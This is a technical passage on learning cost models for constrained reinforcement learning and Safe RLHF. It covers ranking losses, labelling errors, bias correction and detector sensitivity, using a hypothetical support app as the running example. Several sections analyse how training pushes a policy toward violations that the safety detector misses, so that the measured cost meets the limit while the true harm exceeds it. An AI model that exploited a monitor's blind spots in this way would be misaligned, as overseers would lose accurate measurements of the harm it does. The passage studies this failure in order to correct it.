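Nobody knows the scores in advance, so engineers work backwards from the comparisons. Let $y_w$ be the reply that the rater called more harmful and $y_l$ the other one. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the terms σ(C($y_w$, x) − C($y_l$, x)), and the best scores make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss that training can reduce:

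$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

If 73 of 100 raters call one reply worse than another, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln(73/27), or about 1. A neural network fits all the comparisons at once and computes each score from the reply's text, so it can also score replies that nobody compared.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. If a tactful reply scores 0.5 and a blunt one 1.5, scores of 100.5 and 101.5 would fit the comparisons equally well, so no particular score marks the point at which a reply becomes a violation. Since raters compare replies to the same message, the constant added to the scores can also differ from one message to the next. A policy's average cost over many messages is therefore arbitrary, even if the model ranks every pair correctly, and a limit on that average, such as 0.05,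 is meaningless. This isn't a problem when the score is a reward, because adding a constant to the scores of all replies to a message doesn't change which reply is best.

The size of the difference between two scores is also misleading, because it reflects how consistently raters agree on which reply is worse, not how much worse it is. If all raters agree, the loss keeps widening the gap, regardless of the real difference in harm. A small harm that everyone notices can end up with a larger gap than a grave one that half the raters miss.

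### The borderline reply in Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF gives the score a zero point. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common practice of training a chatbot on a reward model that engineers have fitted to human comparisons. Dai and colleagues added a separate cost model and a limit on its average score, and to their knowledge they were the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. Their crowdworkers had labelled each reply as safe or unsafe as well as ranking it, so the loss can use both kinds of judgement. With s = +1 for a harmful reply and s = −1 for a harmless one, it is

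$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\bigr)\Bigr]-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The added terms look like an ordinary classifier, but they also fit the Bradley-Terry model. Dai and colleagues imagine a reply $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labelling a reply harmful then means ranking it above $y_0$, which has probability σ(C(y, x) − 0) = σ(C(y, x)), and labelling it harmless means ranking it below $y_0$, which has probability σ(−C(y, x)). The sign s covers both cases, and $y_0$ is hypothetical, so it never has to be written.

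Suppose a harmful reply scores 1.5 and a harmless one −0.5. The ranking term is −log σ(2) = 0.13, the label terms are 0.20 and 0.47, and the total is 0.80. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the ranking term unchanged, but the harmless reply's score becomes positive, which wrongly classifies it as harmful, and the total rises to 1.18. The labels therefore determine, separately for each message, the added constant that the rankings cannot.

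Dai and colleagues repeated the whole process three times. In each round they collected new replies and judgements, trained new models and then trained the chatbot further. They tested each cost model on judgements that it had not been trained on:

| Cost model | Pairs ranked correctly | Replies classified correctly as safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
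| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |

The cost models' ranking figures are better than they look, because the crowdworkers agreed with each other about safety only 66.53 per cent of the time. If raters make independent mistakes and each test answer comes from one rater, even a perfect model would match the answers only 79 per cent of the time, and the cost models came close to that.

Dai and colleagues don't explain why classification got worse after the first round, but the most likely reason is that the replies became harder to judge. In the first round, they came from Alpaca-7B, which gave about as many harmful replies as harmless ones. From the second round, they came from a chatbot that had already learned to avoid obvious failures, and the researchers added prompts designed to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

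Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's replies on the evaluation set to be harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after three rounds of training. The evaluation prompts covered the 14 categories of harm and included successful attacks, so neither figure is the rate of harmful replies in ordinary conversations. The crowdworkers' definition of harm also left out flattery and dependence. For the harms it did cover, the result is strong evidence that a learned cost can change a policy's behaviour in the intended direction.

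The rankings seem to have contributed to this. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, according to GPT-4's comparisons. A classifier gives similar scores to all clearly harmful replies, so the policy gets little guidance on which are less harmful.

However, fixing the zero point doesn't make the average meaningful. Safe RLHF gives harmless replies negative costs and limits the average cost, so harmless replies can offset harmful ones. If 90 replies score −2 and 10 score +8, the average is −1, which satisfies a limit of zero although a tenth of the replies are harmful. Dai and colleagues include a setting that lets engineers require a lower average, but the right value depends on how far below zero the model happens to score harmless replies. Treating every negative score as zero would prevent the offsetting, but the positive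 scores would still be in units of agreement among raters.

### Tests against a known cost

Human judgements of harm come with no true cost to check their average against. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) therefore tests learned costs on simulated robots, where the software counts every collision and every moment of speeding. In three tasks a robot walks or runs under a speed limit, and in the other three (Goal, Push and Button) it must reach a place, move a box or press a button without hitting anything.

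A script replaced the raters. It compared complete runs by their true cost and labelled a run safe if its total was within the limit. Each learning method could make up to 20,000 such queries but could not see the true costs. Li and colleagues then trained a policy on each learned cost, using a Lagrange multiplier, and measured the policy's true cost.

The three methods were Safe RLHF's loss, adapted to robots; RLSF, which assigns each moment a cost of 0 or 1; and PbCRL, Li and colleagues' own method. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposed RLSF.

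| Task | Limit | Training on the true cost | Safe RLHF's loss | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 3.26 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 3.66 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.05 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 8.20 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 20.05 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 4.26 | 37.51 |

With Safe RLHF's loss, the policy exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. The evidence from HalfCheetah and Humanoid is weak, because the excess was smaller than the variation between training runs, and even policies trained on the true cost went slightly over on three tasks. But on Goal, Push and Button the excess was 35, 20 and 27 per cent. RLSF stayed too far below the limit on Button, where it used only about a tenth of the permitted cost and the robot earned a negative reward, compared with about 9 for the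 other methods.

An engineer who monitored only the learned cost would have missed the excess on Goal, because the policy's average learned cost was 0.12, almost exactly at the learned limit of zero. Testing the cost model's accuracy would not have helped much either. On Button, the model trained with Safe RLHF's loss was 82 per cent accurate and PbCRL's was 80 per cent, yet only PbCRL's policy kept to the limit.

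Li and colleagues blame the shape of the cost distribution, which is heavy-tailed. A robot that has hit one obstacle is often still among obstacles and tends to hit more, so a few runs have enormous costs. According to Li and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution of scores, without the long tail.

Suppose 90 of 100 runs cost 10 each and the other 10 cost 150 each. The average is 24, above a limit of 20. A cost model that scores the safe runs −0.5 and the unsafe ones +4 ranks and classifies them all correctly, but its average score is −0.05, just under the limit of zero. Further training would do little to raise the +4, because at that score the model already gives the label "unsafe" a probability of 98 per cent. A run that cost 21 would have the same label as one that cost 150, and comparing the two would show only which was worse.

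PbCRL's main remedy is a "dead zone" above the border. For unsafe runs, it replaces log σ(C) in the loss with log σ(C − δ), where δ is positive, so an unsafe run must score δ higher to get the same loss. In the example, δ = 1 would raise the unsafe scores from about 4 to about 5. The average would then be +0.05, and λ would start to rise.

Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone raises the score of every unsafe run at each step of training. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier tail, meaning that more runs exceed any given positive score. But adding the same constant to all unsafe scores would also do this. The proof therefore shows that the dead zone moves scores in the right direction, but doesn't show that it restores the true distances between bad runs and terrible ones.

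The policy's true cost depends heavily on δ. On Goal, it was 28.05 with no dead zone, 27.46 with δ = 0.1, 18.50 with δ = 1 and 16.49 with δ = 2. Researchers who know the true cost can use it to see that 1 is about right, but the designer of a support app would not have it. PbCRL partly solves this problem by collecting new labels while the policy trains, then adjusting δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. When Li and colleagues left out this stage, the true cost on Goal was 22.70, so the dead zone alone was not enough.

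Matching the share of unsafe runs still doesn't measure how bad they are. If the ten unsafe runs in the example had a cost of 25 each instead of 150, the share would still be 10 per cent, but the average would be 11.5, well within the limit. PbCRL also spreads the scores out, because a policy learns slowly from a cost that hardly varies. On Goal, this raised the reward from 20.7 to 23.4 at about the same true cost, but it is another reason not to read the scores as amounts of harm.

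The heavy-tail explanation probably accounts for only part of the problem. On Goal, the learned distribution was much closer to the true one with PbCRL than with Safe RLHF's loss (distances of 16.8 and 42.7, where 0 is a perfect match). On a driving task with a blocked road, the distances were almost the same (5.9 and 6.0), but the policy trained with Safe RLHF's loss exceeded the limit there too.

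### From collisions to emotional harm

Emotional harm could easily be heavy-tailed. Most of the support app's messages do no harm, but a cold answer to someone who mentions suicide may lead them to stop mentioning it, then stop using the app and miss their next appointment. If a few conversations account for most of the harm, a score that stops rising once the model is confident of the label "harmful" will understate the average harm.

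The robot experiments can't show how large this error would be. The software adds up a total cost for each robot run, but Safe RLHF scores one reply at a time, so its data don't include consequences that unfold over several turns. The limit was also built into the robot labels, because a run counted as "safe" if its total cost was no more than 20 or 40. Crowdworkers don't compare a reply with any total when they label it unsafe.

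The simulated raters were also perfect, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. In an additional test, they corrupted some of the preference labels. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, PbCRL's learned distribution on Goal was still closer to the true one than the distribution learned with Safe RLHF's loss, but with 30 per cent wrong it was slightly further away (82.8 compared with 79.6). If the crowdworkers' mistakes were independent, their agreement of 66.53 per cent would mean that about 21 per cent of their answers were wrong, which is between those two error rates. The test measured only the distribution of scores, so it doesn't show whether the policies would still have kept to the limit.

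Li and colleagues also tried PbCRL on a small language model, using the human judgements from Safe RLHF. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, PbCRL's replies beat the original model's on harmlessness 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF's replies. This is encouraging, but the experiment had no true cost for comparison, so it can't show that Safe RLHF had understated the harm or that PbCRL had corrected the error. For a support app, the robot results are a good reason to distrust a learned average cost that sits exactly at its limit, but they don't justify any particular value of δ.

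### Scores from safe and unsafe labels

A cost model can also be trained without rankings. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) trained one on 2,500 prompt-reply pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Its score is σ(f), where f is the network's raw output. The score always lies between 0 and 1, so harmless replies can't have negative costs that offset the costs of harmful ones. If the model is well calibrated, raters will judge about 30 per cent of the replies with a score of 0.3 to be unsafe. The average score then estimates the share of all replies that raters would judge unsafe, and a limit of 0.05 on that average means about 5 per cent of replies at most.

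Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model classifies safe replies as unsafe too often, the opposite of the error that Li and colleagues found. When raters compare two harmless replies, they have to rank one as more harmful, which pushes its score up towards the unsafe side. For k replies to a prompt there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In their worked example, with about five replies, a reply that raters had labelled safe gets a cost of +0.1.

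The example counts each label once, but in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with the labels of both replies. The label terms therefore grow as fast as the ranking terms. If the safest reply has a cost of −0.9, as in the example, the other safe reply's best score C satisfies

$$\sigma(C)=1-\sigma(C+0.9)=\sigma(-0.9-C)\quad\Rightarrow\quad C=-0.45$$

This stays on the safe side however many comparisons there are. The ranking pulls the score towards zero, so a poorly fitted model might still get it wrong, but the loss doesn't force the error.

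Pandit and colleagues also have experimental evidence, which is harder to dismiss. They applied their cost model and the Safe RLHF cost model to 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF chatbot. The Safe RLHF model rated 94 replies safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of those. Pandit and colleagues' model rated 786 safe, and the experts agreed on 714. So the Safe RLHF model must have flagged as unsafe at least 628 replies that the experts considered safe. One of the replies it rated unsafe was a refusal that told the user social engineering is dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In a support app, such a model would penalise a reply that asks users directly whether they are thinking about suicide, even though that is often the right question.

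On XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts in which some harmless requests contain alarming words, the Safe RLHF model scored 0.07 for its own chatbot's replies, while human judges scored 0.89. Alarming words may not fully explain the gap. Dai and colleagues had measured about 85 per cent accuracy on their own data, so perhaps the zero point that the model learned from one collection of replies was wrong for another. Engineers could correct a uniform shift in scores with a few hundred new labels, but they would have to retrain a model that depended on keywords.

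A cost model can wrongly flag many harmless replies by scoring them slightly above zero, while scoring disastrous replies above zero but far too low. Whether the average cost is too high or too low then depends on how many of each the policy produces.

It is also unclear whether labels alone make better training data. When people compared the two chatbots' replies to 1,172 prompts for harmlessness, they preferred Pandit and colleagues' 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty, and they left separating the effects of the two changes to future work. They also found that 106 of 120 replies to adversarial prompts were safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but this result relies on the cost model they had used in training. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a plain classifier worked less well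 than their combined loss.

A score trained on yes-or-no labels also carries no information about severity. Pandit and colleagues list graded labels as a possible improvement. For example, a designer could train one model to estimate the chance of a violation and another to estimate its severity on a scale with agreed examples, then multiply the two estimates. The average score would then measure an amount of harm, to the extent that the scale was right.

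### One label for a whole conversation

When a rater gives one label to a whole conversation, the policy needs to learn which of its messages caused the violation. Chirra and colleagues assume that a rater labels a stretch of behaviour unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe moment. The probability that the whole stretch is safe is then the product of the probabilities that each moment is safe.

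When a stretch is long, this product is close to zero and gives unstable training signals. RLSF avoids this by giving every moment its stretch's label and training an ordinary classifier on those labels. With enough data, a moment gets a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the support app opens every conversation with the same greeting, and 60 per cent of the conversations contain a violation. The greeting occurs more often in unsafe conversations than in safe ones, so RLSF gives it a cost of 1. A truly harmful message never gets a cost of 0, because every conversation that contains it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues show that the learned cost can therefore overstate the true cost but not understate it, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The guarantee requires enough data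 and raters who make no mistakes.

This explains why RLSF was so cautious in Li and colleagues' tests, where one label covered a whole run. Chirra and colleagues labelled every moment separately in their own version of Goal. With a cost limit of 40, the robot's true cost was 35.08 and its reward was 24.65, compared with 26.16 for the best run trained on the true cost. One label per run was enough on simpler tasks. On Walker2d with a speed limit, the robot broke the limit in 0.05 per cent of steps and got about 94 per cent of the reward of the best run trained on the true cost. Coarse labels therefore cause most of RLSF's caution, and a designer can reduce it by collecting finer ones.

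Chirra and colleagues reduce the effort of collecting judgements by asking only about runs that contain enough unfamiliar situations. In their experiments this took about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than choosing 2,000 runs at random or by the model's uncertainty. A clinic could decide which conversations its clinicians should read in the same way, but it would miss harm in conversations that look familiar, as flattering ones usually do.

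RLSF requires the limit in advance. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that the limit is unknown and that the only information is one safe or unsafe label for each run. If a cost for each step and a limit b are learned together, with σ(b − total cost) as the probability of a safe run, these labels determine neither the total cost nor the limit. For example, a total of 3 with a limit of 5 gives the same probability as a total of 13 with a limit of 15.

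Low and Kumar instead estimate how likely the run is to be safe after each step, and attribute each drop to the step that caused it. Suppose the estimates after four turns of a conversation are 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.40. Dividing each estimate by the previous one (and the first by 1) gives factors of 0.98, 0.99, 0.41 and 1, whose product is the final 0.40. The negative logarithms of these factors, 0.02, 0.01, 0.89 and 0, are costs that can be added up, and the third turn accounts for nearly all of the total. If the average total stays below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, then by the model's estimates at least 90 per cent of runs are safe.

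This suits gradual harm better than labelling single messages, because the estimate after each turn can depend on everything that came before. For example, each of two hundred flattering messages could lower the estimate slightly. The limit can also be read as a share of conversations, though that share doesn't measure how bad the unsafe ones are.

The method assumes that no later step can make a run safer. Low and Kumar argue that this is reasonable where an unsafe action can't be undone, as with a collision. But in a conversation, a hurtful remark followed by a sincere apology may do less harm than the remark alone, and a rater who reads to the end may call the whole conversation safe. The model can represent this only by giving the remark itself a low cost. The apology can never reduce the cost, so the policy would get no direct credit for apologising.

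The labels must also reflect a single tolerance. In Low and Kumar's experiments, a script applied the same hidden limit to every run. If one clinician accepts a clumsy reply in an otherwise good conversation and another doesn't, the model will learn a tolerance somewhere between theirs.

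## What labelling errors do to a cost limit

The limit in a CMDP applies only to the average cost. A cost model can be wrong about many individual replies and still give the right average if its errors cancel. If they don't, the average can be several times too high or too low, even when the model is right about most replies. For now, we assume a fixed policy to exclude the effects of training, so the true cost stays the same and only the measurement can be wrong.

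### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose each measured cost has the same kinds of error as the ratings modelled earlier, a constant bias b and a random error with mean zero. If J is the average cost per moment, then

$$J_{\text{measured}}=J_C+b$$

The random errors do not change this expected value, but they still affect λ, because training estimates the cost from a limited number of moments. Suppose the support app uses its best policy, which has a true cost of exactly 0.05, and engineers record 1,000 moments per round. The recorded average has a standard deviation of 0.007, because the number of prompts to vulnerable users varies by chance. If each score also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.012, and the 1,000 noisy scores are only as informative as about 350 exact ones.

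With η = 0.6, λ moves by about 0.007 in a typical round although it should stay still. Over 100 rounds with a fixed policy, these steps add up to a drift of about 0.07. Engineers can reduce the drift by scoring more moments, which costs money, or by choosing a smaller η, which makes λ slower to respond to a real excess.

A constant bias $b$ changes the effective limit from $d$ to $d - b$, because training enforces $J_C + b \le d$. With a limit of 0.05, a bias of 0.02 lowers the effective limit to 0.03, and the app prompts at 15 per cent of vulnerable moments instead of 25 per cent. A bias of −0.02 raises the effective limit to 0.07, and the app prompts at 35 per cent. With a bias of 0.06, the measured cost would exceed the limit even if the app never prompted, so λ would rise for as long as training continued. Li and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's ranking loss understated costs, which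 is a bias in the negative, more dangerous direction.

A designer who knew the bias could move the limit by the same amount. Chirra and colleagues tried adjusting the limit for RLSF, which tends to overestimate costs and produce overly conservative policies. They added a constant to the limit on a task where a robot must stay within a boundary, and larger constants gave better results. But the policy is guaranteed to meet the true limit only if the constant is no larger than the bias, and they concede that the bias can't be estimated in advance.

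When labels are yes or no, the errors on a given message can't average zero, because a mistake can only raise a harmless message's cost from 0 to 1 or lower a violation's from 1 to 0. Even a rater who presses the wrong button at random 15 per cent of the time therefore biases the average cost, usually upwards, because harmless messages far outnumber violations.

### False alarms and missed violations

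Let v be the true violation rate, m the measured one, Se the sensitivity (the share of violations flagged) and Sp the specificity (the share of harmless messages not flagged). Then

$$m=\text{Se}\cdot v+(1-\text{Sp})(1-v)$$

The first term counts detected violations and the second counts false alarms.

A rater who presses the wrong button 15 per cent of the time has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are violations, a true rate of 2 per cent. The rater flags 17 of the 20 violations and 147 of the 980 harmless messages. The measured rate is therefore 16.4 per cent, and about nine in ten flags are false.

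Reducing true violations cannot bring the measured rate under a 5 per cent limit. If the app replaced all 20 violations with harmless messages, the rate would fall only to 15 per cent, and λ would keep rising. If silence is never flagged, the app could still meet the limit by withholding about two-thirds of its harmless messages.

Now take a detector with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.99, and a true rate of 10 per cent. Of 1,000 messages, it flags 30 of the 100 violations and 9 of the 900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 3.9 per cent, so the limit looks satisfied although the true rate is twice as high. Since the measured rate is below the limit, λ falls, and training leaves room for even more violations. Setting m equal to the limit d and solving for v gives the highest true rate that the constraint allows:

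$$v_{\max}=\frac{d+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

For this detector, a nominal limit of 5 per cent is really a limit of 13.8 per cent. For the careless rater, the formula gives −14 per cent, which no policy can achieve. The designer would not have seen these problems from overall accuracy. In these examples the detector labels about 92 per cent of messages correctly and the careless rater about 85 per cent, so the detector scores higher even though it misses most of the harm.

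False alarms and missed violations can also offset each other in a measured rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) evaluates an AI judge that checks whether the products or films a language model recommends are in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, yet its measured rate was only 4 percentage points off, because the false positives cancelled half of the false negatives. That may be accurate enough for a published statistic, but a policy learns from the costs of individual messages, so each of the 24 errors would train it incorrectly.

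### Correcting the measured rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction, which solves the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat v=\frac{m+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

This gives the right answer in both cases: (0.164 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.02 for the careless rater and (0.039 − 0.01)/0.29 = 0.10 for the insensitive detector. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI judges and gives a confidence interval.

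The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity. Estimating these takes validation data, a set of cases that have both a label from the detector and a trustworthy label. The error rates must also be the same in the validation data and the main data (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). The method fails if the detector flags violations and harmless cases equally often, because the denominator is then zero.

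Their example shows how uncertain the result can be. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, which is based on 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate would have been nearly 6 per cent if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

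*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports impossible results like this for one of its catalogues, where specificity was estimated from three labels and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Correcting a weak detector's flags may not be worthwhile. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 random messages from the support app and find 100 violations. Their count alone gives a rate of 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The designer could instead use the 1,000 messages to estimate the insensitive detector's error rates, then correct its flags on another 10,000 messages. The corrected rate would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the designer would do better to use the clinicians' count alone.

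*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests PPI++, a method that makes better use of a weak judge. It starts from the rate in the labelled messages and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rates in the unlabelled and labelled messages. The fraction is smaller for a worse judge, so a useless judge leaves the clinicians' count unchanged. In the example, PPI++ would reduce the standard error from 0.95 to about 0.86 points, a modest gain for 10,000 extra verdicts.

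Labelling errors cannot always be corrected after the fact. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in conversations with transaction agents. If such a judge flags defects in 10 per cent of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29 to 56 per cent, though this range is only a rough illustration. In one test the judge flagged no defects, and no reweighting of zero flags can recover the true rate. In a CMDP, a measured cost of zero drives λ to zero, even if the app is harming its users.

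### Error rates that differ or change

Suppose 80 per cent of the app's users show their distress openly and 20 per cent hide it. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, with a specificity of 0.95 for both. The true violation rates are 2 and 12 per cent respectively. Sensitivity across all violations is 0.54, and correcting with this figure gives the right overall rate of 4 per cent. But if the designer uses the same figure for each group separately, the corrected rates are 3.5 and 6.1 per cent, so the estimate for the second group misses about half its violations.

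Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates and applying the correction separately in each group. This requires enough labelled violations from every group, including the one whose violations are hardest to find. Groups can be defined by difficulty as well as by demographics. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, on faults in industrial machines, corrects human reviewers' verdicts separately for easy and difficult recordings. It assumes a false-alarm rate of 5 to 10 per cent for the easy recordings and 15 to 30 per cent for a pool with many difficult ones. On the hardest recordings, the rate was 58 per cent. A clinic that validates its detector against human labels may have to correct those labels too.

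A detector's error rates can also change when the policy changes. Suppose the designer measures the insensitive detector's error rates once, and a new version of the app then commits subtler violations, of which the detector catches 15 per cent instead of 30. The true rate is still 10 per cent, but the measured rate falls to 2.4 per cent. Correcting it with the old sensitivity gives 4.8 per cent, so the designer wrongly concludes that the app meets the limit. Training is likely to lower the detector's sensitivity in this way, because it does not penalise violations that the detector misses.

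Fiedler found a severe case of this with real models. He had AI judges grade answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from a standard test, and compared the verdicts with the answer key. He summarises a judge's quality as J = Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. This J is also the denominator of the correction and is unrelated to the expected cost. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's.

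Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When the Rogan-Gladen correction used one set of error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero. The correction made the error much larger because it divides any mismatch in the error rates by J. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

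The policies before and after a round of training are also two different models, though probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen. Fiedler advises checking whether J differs between models before using the same error rates for both. For a support app, this would mean collecting new clinical labels after every substantial round of training, rather than running one validation study at the start.

### One detector for the policy and the cost

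The support app has so far recognised every vulnerable moment. Suppose it now relies on a detector that catches 80 per cent of vulnerable moments and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The detector also determines the cost of a prompt, which is 1 at a flagged moment and 0 otherwise. Keerthana and Gupta's framework would easily lead to this arrangement, because the emotion model that informs the policy could also supply the cost.

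With 20 per cent of moments vulnerable, the detector flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24 per cent of moments. Of the other 76 per cent, 4 points are vulnerable moments that it has missed. Prompts at unflagged moments appear to be free, so the app sends all of them. It then uses up the limit at flagged moments, where it can prompt with probability q = 0.05/0.24, or about 21 per cent. The true cost is

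$$0.04+0.16\times\frac{0.05}{0.24}\approx 0.073$$

This is almost 50% over the limit. The app also earns less than it would with perfect detection (0.81 compared with 0.85), because it withholds prompts from people who aren't vulnerable.

| Limit on the measured cost | Prompts at unflagged moments | Prompts at flagged moments | Measured cost | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
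| 0.05 | all | 21% | 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.81 |
| 0.015 | all | 6% | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.775 |
| 0 | all | none | 0 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

To keep the true cost at 0.05, the designer would have to set the limit at 0.015. Even a limit of zero leaves a true cost of 0.04, because the app cannot distinguish the missed vulnerable moments from harmless ones. It could reduce that cost only by prompting less at unflagged moments, which would not lower the measured cost.

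The Rogan-Gladen correction works before training but fails afterwards. When the app prompts at every moment, the corrected cost is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.20, which is right. After training, it is (0.05 − 0.10)/0.70, or about −0.07. The detector is as good as before, but the app now avoids most of the moments that the detector flags, so the detector catches only 45 per cent of the violations that the app still commits.

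A second detector with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would do much better. It would flag about 16.3 per cent of the trained app's prompts. The correction turns this into 9.0 per cent of prompts, or 0.073 per moment, which is the true cost.

### Conditions for bounded violations

Several recent theorems bound the violations of a policy that learns from imperfect information, and they differ in what may be imperfect. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) covers costs that change from one episode to the next, as they might if clinicians' standards varied from week to week. Over T episodes, the total excess over the limit, with no credit for episodes under it, grows roughly as √T + C. C, which the paper calls corruption, adds up how far the average costs (or rewards) in each episode are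 from some fixed set of values.

Dividing by T gives an average excess of about 1/√T + C/T, ignoring constants. After 10,000 episodes the first term is 0.01, and it keeps shrinking as random noise averages out. If the costs differ from their usual level by 0.02 in every episode, C has reached 200 by then, and the second term stays at 0.02 however long training lasts.

The theorem does not guarantee protection against biased labels. Its corruption measures change in the costs, not how far the recorded costs are from the true ones. If raters understate every cost by the same 0.02 in every episode, the corruption is zero, because the fixed values can be 0.02 lower too. The theorem then bounds the excess in the understated cost.

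Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study a program that can't observe the state directly, much as a support app can't observe vulnerability. Its policy uses only a window of the last l actions and the observations around them. The resulting error in the expected discounted cost is at most

$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

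so the program can enforce a limit of d − δ(l) on the approximate cost and still satisfy the original limit d. Their learning algorithm, which also uses a Lagrange multiplier, comes with bounds on the average excess and on the lost reward after a finite number of rounds.

The result has two main conditions. First, some policy must have a cost well below the limit (by more than 2δ(l) if the designer tightens the limit by δ(l)). The support app meets this condition easily, since staying silent has zero cost. Second, the influence of old information must shrink over time. If two observers start with different beliefs about the user and then see the same action and observation, the gap between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fraction κ.

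With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, reducing the error to 1 requires a window of 94 steps, compared with the app's limit of 5 on the same scale. Zaccaria and colleagues tested their algorithm on small grid worlds. In a support app, the fading condition is doubtful, because a suicide attempt that a user mentioned months ago can matter more than anything from the past week.

More importantly, the program in their model receives the true cost after every action, even though it has no access to the state that produced it. For emotional harm, nobody supplies that number. But the designer can still tighten the limit to allow for measurement error, if that error can be bounded for every policy that training might reach. In the detector example, the true cost exceeds the measured one by at most 0.04, which happens when the app prompts at every moment the detector leaves unflagged and at none that it flags.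 A measured limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the true cost under 0.05, as long as the detector's miss rate stays at 20 per cent.

Other guarantees also leave out labelling errors. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses safe or unsafe labels on a random sample of recorded runs to certify policies learned from a fixed dataset. In its experiments, the labels come from the benchmark's own cost function so that labeller error does not confound the results.

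Costs can be underestimated even when the labels are correct. Constrained methods usually learn to predict future costs, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies predictions that are too low as a key cause of violations during training. Its method stores unsafe states in memory and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, which greatly reduced violations while keeping reward similar. Deliberately overestimating costs is a reasonable precaution for a support app too, though it would require examples of harm to store.

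Experiments with imperfect costs are more encouraging than the theory. Low, Gong and Kumar report that TraCeS, their method for learning costs from one label per run, tolerated moderate-to-high label noise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the true cost with one that language models predicted. The programs had to reach goals while avoiding a hazard, such as lava, that a person had described in ordinary language. One model condensed the instruction, and another compared it with a text description of the current situation. The cost was 1 if the two were similar enough.

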